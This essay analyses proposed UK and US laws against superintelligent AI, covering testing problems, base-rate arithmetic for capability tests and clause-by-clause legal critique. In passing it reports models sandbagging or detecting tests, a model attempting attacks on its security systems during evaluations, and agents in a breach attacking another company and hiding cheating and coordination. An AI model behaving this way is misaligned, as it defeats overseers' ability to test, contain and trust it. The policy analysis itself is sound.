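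Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. The model may have seen a test's answers during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI worried that contamination explained Astra's perfect score, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes contamination a less likely explanation for the perfect score. But if a statute had named the original test, the prosecutor would have had to rely on the weaker evidence.

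Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. OpenAI uses the term *sandbagging* for a model's tendency to perform differently in tests than in real conditions. Its framework calls for testing methods that overcome this, or for a cautious estimate of what the model could do if it tried. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its standard for preventing sabotage by AI systems, partly because models are increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing".

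This makes one of OpenAI's own results difficult to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in Astra's behaviour, and it may well be right, but a model that recognised that it was being tested would also have scored zero.

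Independent measurements can be unstable too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task each model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits for superintelligent systems that would be easier to calculate, based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A number that only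 the company can calculate would be an unfair basis for convicting a defendant and a poor means of catching a guilty company.

Testing for a narrower ability, such as one of the "precursor skills" in the UK bill of 2026, would not remove these difficulties. The best evidence of a capability is a demonstration. If a model produces a working attack on a well-defended browser, and the browser's maker confirms the flaw, contamination and lucky guesses no longer plausibly explain the result. A failed test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, because the tester may not have tried hard enough or the model may have performed below its ability. Even after a successful demonstration, people can dispute whether a threshold has been met. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and its September post described attacks on only a few.

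### What a positive result means

Suppose that 1 model in 50 has a forbidden capability. A test catches 90% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. These figures are invented, but few real tests of dangerous capabilities are likely to be much more accurate. Among 1,000 models:

- 20 have the capability, and the test flags 18 of them.
- 980 do not have it, and the test flags 49 of them.

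The test flags 67 models, of which 18 (about 27%) have the capability. Models without it are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

In general, if *p* is the proportion of models with the capability, *s* the proportion of those that the test catches, and *f* the proportion of the rest that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged model has the capability is:

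**p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

The answer depends heavily on which models the developer or regulator tests:

| Models with the capability | Flagged models that have it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 27% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

A compute threshold is worth applying before capability tests because, if it removes most of the small, harmless models, a positive result among the rest is more likely to be correct. But nobody knows what proportion of a new generation of models is dangerous, and a jury would have to guess.

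A second test would help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 87% of the models that both tests flagged would have the capability. In practice the mistakes would often be related, because a model that had seen the answers to one public test might have seen the answers to the other.

Even a 27% chance is ample reason to restrict access to a model and improve its security while experts examine it more closely, but 87% is still too low for a criminal conviction. A legislature could instead require developers to notify a regulator and contain the model after a positive result. A prosecutor could then charge a developer that hid the result or ignored these duties, without having to prove exactly what the model could do.

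### The incentive not to test

An offence of *knowingly* possessing a dangerous model would have the same drawback as the subjective test of recklessness, because a company that tested thoroughly would produce the evidence against itself. The usual reply is to impose a duty to test, which would make skipping the tests a regulatory offence whatever the model could do. The EU already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it conceded that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with legal requirements in mind, says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development.

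The penalty for not testing would have to be large. Suppose a company thinks a test has a 10% chance of revealing a forbidden ability, and that the resulting delays would cost $300 million. The expected cost of testing is then $30 million, plus the price of the test itself. A company that cared only about money would rather pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. A rule that stopped the company from training the model further or using it until the company had filed the results would work much better.

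A reluctant company might also run weak tests. Independent testers are the obvious answer, and in November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the testers can receive unfinished models, source code and training data where an evaluation requires them, and that METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This is much better than a company's own summary, but OpenAI made the agreements under a voluntary accord with the White House. A statutory duty should let a regulator choose the testers and decide what they may see.

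The Hugging Face breach raises a more awkward objection, because it happened during a test. Testing for dangerous capabilities is itself dangerous, and a law that required more testing without adequate containment could cause the accidents it was meant to prevent. Bonk reports that California, in its lawsuit, blames OpenAI for choosing to test models it knew to be dangerous. If courts treated that choice as wrongful in itself, companies would again have a reason to avoid testing. Poor containment is the more sensible target, so a duty to test should specify how securely the developer must hold the model before the test begins and who has the authority to stop the test.

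## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, 2026

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to set out to improve certain dangerous capabilities of an AI system, regardless of the system's test scores. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

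The clause numbers below come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from about May 2026. An MP can introduce a bill with little more than a title and supply the text later, so some wording may have changed by September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, which has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities", but this makes no legal difference.

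### What counts as superintelligence

Clause 3 defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to neutralise, evade or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to how intelligent the system is. A narrow program that could only disable every police computer in the country might therefore qualify. The definition would exclude a system that outperformed every mathematician if it posed no threat to the state.

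This suits a security bill and avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence. But Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the bill defines superintelligence by its outcomes. The bill therefore has the weakness the lawyer on LessWrong saw in outcome-based bans.

Clause 3 also does not require the system to act on its own. It could cover a hacking tool that a hostile state aimed at the police, and some existing models may be close to qualifying. Sobel's earlier proposal for emergency shutdown powers had a narrower definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that could "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability.

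### Resources, skills and accelerants

The bill also regulates three kinds of precursor to ASI, so prosecutors would rarely need to prove that anyone was close to building an ASI system. The Home Secretary would list these precursors in regulations, and the bill specifies the first entries.

| Precursor | First entries on the list | Main rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Suppliers keep records and report suspicions | Civil penalty, with no figure given |
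| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, gaining funds, developing high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against improving them | Fine set by regulations, but life for deliberate improvement |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Nobody may pursue them | Life |

*Resources* are measurable inputs that are essential to building an ASI system. The bill sets no compute threshold, and a company could buy or rent as many AI chips as it liked. Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates would have to record who their customers are, how much compute each one gets and, if they know it, what the compute is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of using compute for an offence under the bill.

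Banks already report suspicious payments in much the same way. A supplier can count chips but usually can't see what a customer is training on them. Ten thousand chips used for weather forecasting look much like ten thousand used for a hacking model, so the records would probably be most useful once investigators already had a suspect.

*Skills* are capabilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The four on the first list cover only what a system can do "independently", meaning that any human involvement is nominal, limited to helping at the system's direction, or too slight to amount to real control. A model that could break into a network unaided has the hacking skill even if it has never tried, but a model that can find software flaws only when an engineer directs each step does not.

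Developers would have to take precautions, set out in regulations, to avoid "material" improvements in these skills. They would have to filter their training data, make sure that training did not reward the forbidden behaviour, and manage harmless abilities that might carry over to these skills. Those abilities presumably include programming, since a model that writes better software will often be better at attacking it.

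Before making these regulations, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament an assessment explaining which danger each precaution addresses and why it goes no further than necessary. They would then have to review the assessment at least every six months. These requirements are good, and they address Anthropic's 2024 complaint that governments would impose precautions without knowing whether they worked. The burden on each developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk its work creates.

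*Accelerants* are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only one on the first list is automated AI research, which aims to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

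Clause 14 makes it a crime to pursue an accelerant intentionally. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted to build superintelligence. This is the easiest of the bill's prohibitions to obey, because a laboratory knows whether its staff approve each stage. It may also be the easiest to evade, because the definition of an accelerant does not disregard "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, as the definition of a skill does. An engineer who clicked "approve" on 200 experimental designs without reading them might keep the company within the law.

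### Intent and recklessness

Clause 7 contains the main offence. A person commits it by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop an ASI system or facilitate its development, or by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either.

The clause then defines "facilitate" broadly, so that activities designed to facilitate an ASI system include any designed to materially improve a listed skill. A company that deliberately trained a model to hack more effectively without human help would therefore commit the intentional offence, even if it had never considered superintelligence. This resembles the presumption in MIRI's draft treaties, under which exceeding a training limit counts as aiming for superintelligence. The bill is fairer in one respect, because the company must have been trying to improve a dangerous ability.

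Read literally, the bill would have some strange results, such as a possible life sentence for an employee who made an investment firm's automated trading system more profitable. The third skill, gaining funds, covers a system that can independently obtain enough money to buy services or equipment, and a trading system might well be able to do that. A court would surely look for a way to avoid such a result, as the US Supreme Court did when prosecutors used a chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, but little in the bill would help it do so.

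Clause 7 also rules out three defences to the intentional offence. A developer can't rely on the benefits it hoped to produce, its compliance with a voluntary safety code, or the fact that the work was part of research into something else. The bill has no exception for peaceful purposes, unlike American law on biological agents, and no provision for licences, unlike nuclear law. Its prohibitions also bind the Crown, so they would apply to government laboratories as well as private ones.

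The reckless offence, in clause 8, has two parts. First, the work must have carried a substantial risk of developing or facilitating an ASI system. Second, the developer must have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. For recklessness, English law usually requires that the defendant was aware of the risk. Under clause 8, a developer that never checked for the risk could still be guilty, which removes some of the incentive to avoid testing.

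Two rules make prosecution easier. The first presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a listed skill, or was materially connected with one. Under the second, if a developer failed to take the precautions required by regulation and the failure was connected with the risk, that failure is enough to show reckless disregard "in the absence of evidence to the contrary".

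Together, these rules could turn a missed precaution into an offence that carries a life sentence. Failing to filter a training dataset would by itself lead to a fine. If the model then became materially better at hacking, the prosecutor could use the improvement to establish the risk and the missing filter to establish recklessness. The developer would have to produce evidence in its favour or face conviction.

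It is unclear whether the developer could dispute the presumption of risk, because only the second rule mentions contrary evidence. A court might infer that the drafters meant the first rule to be conclusive. That would be harsh on a company whose small, weak model had improved at hacking but was still bad at it.

A developer also gets limited credit for containing a dangerous system. In deciding whether the developer was reckless, the court must consider extra precautions, but not those that manage the dangers of an ASI system instead of preventing its development. Even an excellent emergency shutdown system would not count towards acquittal, though a judge could take it into account at sentencing.

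### Penalties and powers to stop work

An individual convicted of the main offence, or of pursuing an accelerant, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court could add 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million a day. The EU's AI Act uses 3% rather than 10% of turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

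After a conviction, the court must order relevant weights, data, code and hardware to be forfeited and destroyed, unless investigators need them. The draft makes no exception for property belonging to someone other than the offender. Taken literally, it means a cloud provider could lose its chips because a customer used them to commit a crime.

Clause 22 spreads liability widely within a company. Anyone partly responsible for an offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it. This could include a junior engineer who started a training run on a manager's instructions. An individual has a defence, but must show all three of the following:

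- They had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence.
- They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
- They took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

Engineers at a leading laboratory would find the second condition very hard to meet, because they know better than almost anyone what their work might lead to. The company cannot use this defence.

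The bill is meant to stop people from hiding accidents because they fear prosecution. It would require the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme for developers who had taken specified precautions and still produced a forbidden result. People who reported somebody else's offence before coming under investigation themselves could have their liability reduced. The bill leaves the details of developers' protection to regulations, but a company that has just discovered a dangerous ability needs to know how much protection it would get before it reports.

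Officials could also intervene without a prosecution. The Home Secretary could issue a *suspension notice* ordering a developer to stop an activity if they reasonably believed that the developer had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to an ASI system. An *emergency direction* could be issued without any breach if a skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. Ignoring either order could lead to two years in prison.

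Emergency directions have better safeguards than suspension notices, although they are the broader power. A direction can last at most six months. The Home Secretary must consider less restrictive measures before giving one and explain any renewal to Parliament. A suspension notice can last for any period it specifies. The draft provides no appeal against either, so a company would have to ask the High Court for judicial review.

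Inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant and test any AI system they found there. They could also forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping the results. This restriction would help with contamination, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen.

### A laboratory that builds a defensive model

Suppose the regulations under the bill are in force, and a laboratory in Bristol wants to protect hospitals from cyberattacks. It has 60 staff and a turnover of £50 million.

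1. **It rents 2,000 AI chips from a British data centre.** This is not an offence in itself. The data centre, if designated, records the laboratory's name, the amount of compute and its stated purpose. But if the laboratory has already decided to do forbidden training, the rental might be part of the main offence, or an attempt to commit it.

2. **It collects thousands of examples of real attacks as training data.** The regulations would probably require it to filter out much of this material. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is an offence, punishable by a fine. A hospital's need for protection might be a reasonable excuse, but the bill does not say so.

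3. **It trains the model.** If the aim is a model that explains flaws and writes repairs while an engineer directs the work, the laboratory is not trying to improve a listed skill. If the aim is a model that can break into a test network unaided, to show the hospital where it is weak, the laboratory commits the intentional offence as soon as it begins. Its good motive is no defence. The fine could reach £18 million, or 36% of its turnover, and its managers could go to prison for life.

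4. **The repair model turns out to be a skilled hacker anyway.** The laboratory did not intend this, so the prosecutor would have to prove recklessness. Clause 8 presumes that there was a substantial risk. If the laboratory took every required precaution, the prosecutor must still show that a reasonable developer would have stopped. If it skipped the filtering in step 2, it must produce evidence to avoid conviction.

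5. **It lets AI agents run experiments overnight to improve the model.** If an engineer chooses the designs and approves each material stage beforehand, this is lawful. If the agents devise new training methods, test them and build on the best ones while everyone is asleep, the laboratory is probably committing the accelerant offence, and the main offence as well. One agent adjusting a single setting is unlikely to count as a "substantial" part of the research.

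6. **It tests the result and finds that the model can break into well-defended networks.** The laboratory could use the self-reporting scheme, if it can show that it took the required measures. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction the same day, whether or not the laboratory had broken any law.

The two versions of step 3 might use nearly the same data, chips and code. Telling them apart would therefore depend largely on internal messages showing what the company was trying to build, and a cautious company would describe every project as a repair tool. The bill also gives companies no way to get permission for the more ambitious version. British researchers probably could not have lawfully built the hacking model that OpenAI used to find flaws in Firefox.

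A licence for vetted defensive work would deal with the problem better than a general defence of good intentions, which every developer would claim. ControlAI might reply that a licensed hacking model can be stolen, and that each exemption brings superintelligence closer. These are reasonable arguments for strict conditions, but much weaker ones for treating the Bristol laboratory like a company trying to overthrow the state.

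### Errors in the draft

Several of the draft's cross-references point to the wrong place. Some of these mistakes are harmless, such as a penalty for breaching "section 14(1)" when clause 14 has no subsections. Others would matter a great deal:

- Clause 20 sets the fine for an offence under "section 13(7)", but that subsection concerns the Home Secretary's duty to review an assessment. The offence of failing to take precautions is in 13(9), which therefore has no penalty attached.
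- Clause 6(5) seems intended to require Parliament's approval before the Home Secretary adds a new accelerant. It refers to itself instead of to 6(4), where the power is. Under the bill's default procedure, regulations stand unless Parliament objects, so a minister could add a research aim to the list, and expose people who pursue it to life imprisonment, without a vote.
- Clause 24 promises whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part". It appears in Part 4, while the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3.

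English judges can correct an obvious drafting error in a statute. The House of Lords did so in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), but warned that judges may have to read criminal legislation more strictly. A defendant facing prison would argue that the court should apply the wording as written.

The Act would come into force three months after becoming law, but the Home Secretary would have six months to create the self-reporting scheme. For up to three months, a developer who committed an offence by accident would have no scheme for reporting it.

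These faults are easy to fix. The word "material", on which much of the main offence depends, is a harder problem. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if someone with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, but this definition applies only to that clause. Clauses 7 and 8 do not define the word, although a life sentence may depend on it there.

### Would the offences be certain enough?

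Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting people of something that was not a crime when they did it. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that the law must also define offences clearly, so that people can know what will make them liable from the wording and, if necessary, from how courts have interpreted it.

The Court does not require perfect precision. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), it upheld a supermarket manager's conviction for unlawfully selling medicinal products, although French courts had disagreed about which products were medicinal. It expected people in business to take special care and get legal advice. English courts have taken a similar view of offences that depend on a jury's judgement. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal rejected two doctors' argument that gross negligence manslaughter was too uncertain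 because the jury had to decide whether their negligence was bad enough to be criminal.

On these authorities, the offence of pursuing automated research would probably survive, because its definition is long but fairly concrete. The offence of intentionally improving a skill also has a reasonable chance of surviving. A laboratory that sets out to double a model's success rate at breaking into networks can hardly claim not to know that the improvement might be material.

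The reckless offence is more doubtful. Whether an improvement was material might depend on tests that could only be run after training, and competent experts could disagree about the results. The regulations may set test thresholds, but only as evidence that is "not conclusive", so a developer that stayed below them could still be guilty. It would help considerably if Parliament created a safe harbour by providing that an improvement below a published threshold is not material, though the offence would then miss a few dangerous models.

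The definition of an ASI system is less certain than any of these. A developer can't look up how much damage to national security is "serious", or how close a model is to defeating the police. This uncertainty might matter little in practice, because prosecutors would usually rely on the precursors.

The presumptions and the individual defence also raise questions about the presumption of innocence, which Article 6 protects. Courts can sometimes soften such rules. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, the House of Lords was prepared to read a defence that the accused had to "prove" as requiring only enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution would then have to disprove the defence. A judge might read clause 22 the same way.

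A British court could not strike down the Act the way an American court can strike down a statute. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, the court would try to interpret the Act compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights. If it couldn't, it could declare the provision incompatible, but the provision would remain in force until Parliament changed it. Parliament therefore has more freedom than Congress and more responsibility for getting the wording right.

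### From a shutdown power to a ban

Sobel had been arguing for a ban since at least December 2025, when he wrote *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* for LabourList. He reminded the government that Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and he proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He thought specialised AI tools could continue to flourish.

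His first, more modest legislative attempt was a 2026 amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. They would get as much notice as possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version in the House of Lords in September. Mondaq's article on UK lawmakers reports that the government rejected the idea.

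A shutdown power of this kind is easier to defend than the bill's criminal offences because it doesn't require deciding who is to blame. It would have been useful in an incident like the Hugging Face breach if the agents had been running in Britain, but it depends on officials noticing the problem in time. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel called the power necessary but limited, and argued that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods once it existed.

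The main argument for acting during development is that ministers could not regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator. A peer made this argument in the Lords in January, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, adds in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down, as the heads of several AI companies had suggested, would do nothing about the threat. That goes too far, since extra time could be used to find ways of controlling these systems, although slowing down does not guarantee that anyone will find them.

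The government has preferred to regulate how people use AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in May that it was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Such rules can do little about a dangerous model that a company never sells. In September the government said Sobel's bill was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

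More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, calling instead for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, but "not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour".

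The Cabinet Office replied to such concerns that no country could tackle the risks alone. This has some force as an objection to the bill, because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and the offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be the most obvious target, but its parent company could move the research to California. The bill would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting about it every six months, but it could not make other countries agree.

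Burnham's position has since moved closer to Sobel's. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" because AI that builds better AI without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Clause 14 would forbid almost exactly this kind of AI development. Burnham, however, proposed an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for the agreement, including human control and independent checks on developers, but announces no new criminal offence.

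If the government wanted a narrower law, it could adopt only the bill's ban on unsupervised AI research and its emergency powers. Those parts deal directly with the danger Burnham described, and they do not require a jury to decide what superintelligence is.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. Private members' bills rarely do without government support, and a single objection can stop one that runs out of debating time. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first of its kind, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill.

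## Bills in the US Congress, September 2025 to November 2026

Members of Congress have proposed stopping AI developers at points ranging from the construction of a data centre to when a model is about to kill people. None of their bills had become law by the end of November 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the closest to the UK bill, would imprison people for developing forbidden systems and halt most work on leading models while the government sets up a regulator.

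### Hawley's testing bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI systems. Developers' duties would include handing over detailed information about how their systems are trained and built.

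Under the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with those duties. The fine for a breach would be at least $1 million a day, and the penalty clause does not mention intent or carelessness.

The minimum fine for one day under this bill equals the maximum for a whole violation under California's SB 53. But it would be less than 2% of daily revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a larger fine.

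The prohibition begins at deployment, so the company in the first example, which trained a model capable of serious cyberattacks and kept it on its own servers, could continue to hold the model if the company cooperated with the Department.

### A moratorium on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) sponsored the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, which would intervene at a much earlier step by stopping companies from building new data centers where they train models. The official version, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee on 25 March.

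The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) covers upgrades to existing data centres as well as new construction. A site counts if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the draft does not define. A site also counts, whatever its computers are used for, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. A large weather-forecasting centre might therefore qualify.

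Twenty megawatts is enough for a serious training run. If each AI chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, the site can power roughly 14,000 chips. At the speeds in the earlier worked example, those chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. One condition is federal approval of AI products before release. Others concern job losses, a public share in AI wealth, electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union labour. Most of the conditions have little to do with dangerous capabilities. They also would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

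The draft would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, appear to have such laws, so this would come close to a worldwide ban on American exports of AI chips.

The draft is broad, but it contains no fines or criminal offences. The Secretary of Energy could demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, and the government could presumably ask a court to stop construction. The moratorium would limit how much computing power the industry could add, but it would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model on existing computing power, including a leased cluster.

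### Waiting for an emergency

Other bills would address emergencies without restricting development. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 appears from its name to be one of them. A bill from October would reportedly require a court order and an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties.

Conditions that strict would protect companies from an official who overreacted to a test score, but they would also exclude most warnings. The Hugging Face breach seems to have fallen well short of either figure, and so would the company with the model on its own servers. Speed is another difficulty, because a company may be able to stop a model in seconds, while a judge would need much longer to read the evidence and decide whether to order the company to stop it.

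### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

Sanders announced this bill on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

The sponsors' summaries set out the definition of superintelligence, the pause, and the maximum penalties. Press reports are the only source for the compute threshold, the recklessness standard, the rules on ownership and finance, and the ten-year ban from the industry.

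The bill's definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Prosecutors could have argued that some existing chatbots met that definition. The release on the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead requires that a system *exceed* human performance across *most* domains.

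The newer wording is much better, but it leaves unclear which humans the system must outperform. A model might do better than the average adult at most mental tasks and still do worse than the best specialist in every field. A developer facing prison would need to know which comparison the court would make.

A system also counts as superintelligent if it can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This definition resembles the UK bill's and is open to the same objection, that nobody can measure such an ability in advance.

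Like the UK bill, therefore, the American one does not rely on that definition alone. It also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to:

- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong, also lists evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself. Casar stressed recursive self-improvement on a call with reporters, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

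The precursor ban would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, unlike a law based on OpenAI's Critical threshold. The agents showed two of the listed characteristics when they attacked another company without permission and, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

Almost any good language model has "the capacity to deceive humans". It can probably write a convincing letter from a bank, even if its developer has trained it to refuse. Unless the bill limits this wording to models that deceive people on their own initiative, or to a measured level of ability, the precursor ban could cover much of the industry. The word "unauthorised" narrows what the bill covers on cyberattacks. A model that breaks into a hospital's network only with the hospital's permission might be lawful, which would leave the Bristol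 laboratory better off than under the UK bill.

According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing a superintelligence. HK01 adds owning or financing one. Possession would therefore be an offence, so a person who downloaded the weights of a forbidden model could be guilty without having trained anything.

The ban on finance could be powerful because large training runs need large investments. Bankers and investors would have to ask what a developer was building before they funded it. But investors may know far less than the developer, and press accounts suggest that the ban extends to systems with precursor characteristics. Someone who bought shares after a company announced that its model could carry out advanced cyberattacks might be taking a legal risk. A sensible version would cover people who fund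 a particular project and know its purpose, not everyone with a stake in the company.

### Who could go to prison

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Developing an atomic weapon already carries at least 25 years, so the sponsors are wrong to call the proposed penalty similar to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The proposed maximum is twice the ordinary maximum for possessing nuclear material without a licence.

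Tom's Guide reports that prison terms would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who break the law recklessly. Employees who are not decision-makers would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01. This distinction is much fairer than clause 22 of the UK bill, which could expose a junior engineer to life imprisonment. A ten-year ban would still end many careers because the field changes so quickly.

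If "reckless" has its usual American meaning, the prosecutor must prove that the person knew of a substantial risk and took it anyway. For the pause, the risk is that a training run will exceed a set amount of compute, and a company's own compute estimate could be enough to show whether the person knew of that risk. For the permanent ban, the risk is that the finished system will be superintelligent or have a precursor characteristic.

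Suppose an executive thinks there is a 5% chance that the next model will be superintelligent, and approves the training run. She would not be liable under the ordinary law of attempt, but she might be under a recklessness standard, if a jury agreed that 5% was a substantial risk. The bill would thus fill that gap in the law. However, a chief executive who sincerely believed that superintelligence was a century away would not be liable, however foolish the belief.

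The penalties also apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the pause or the bans. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, so a statute has to provide for it. A company that had leased a cluster and written a plan to train a forbidden model could therefore be guilty before the run began. "Circumvent" might cover a developer that deliberately split one large training run into two smaller ones.

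For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. A rich company may treat a fine as a cost of business, but it could not treat dissolution that way. However, the penalty's severity might make prosecutors reluctant to use it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and little of it was left when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors might hesitate to dissolve a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals and banks, and a company that expected them to hesitate would fear the penalty less.

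The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that a developer who finds one would sometimes be allowed to fix the model instead of facing prosecution. The sponsors' summaries do not mention any protection for developers who report what they find. Without it, a company that reported a precursor characteristic in its own model would be admitting to a crime.

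### What a pause at 10^25 would stop

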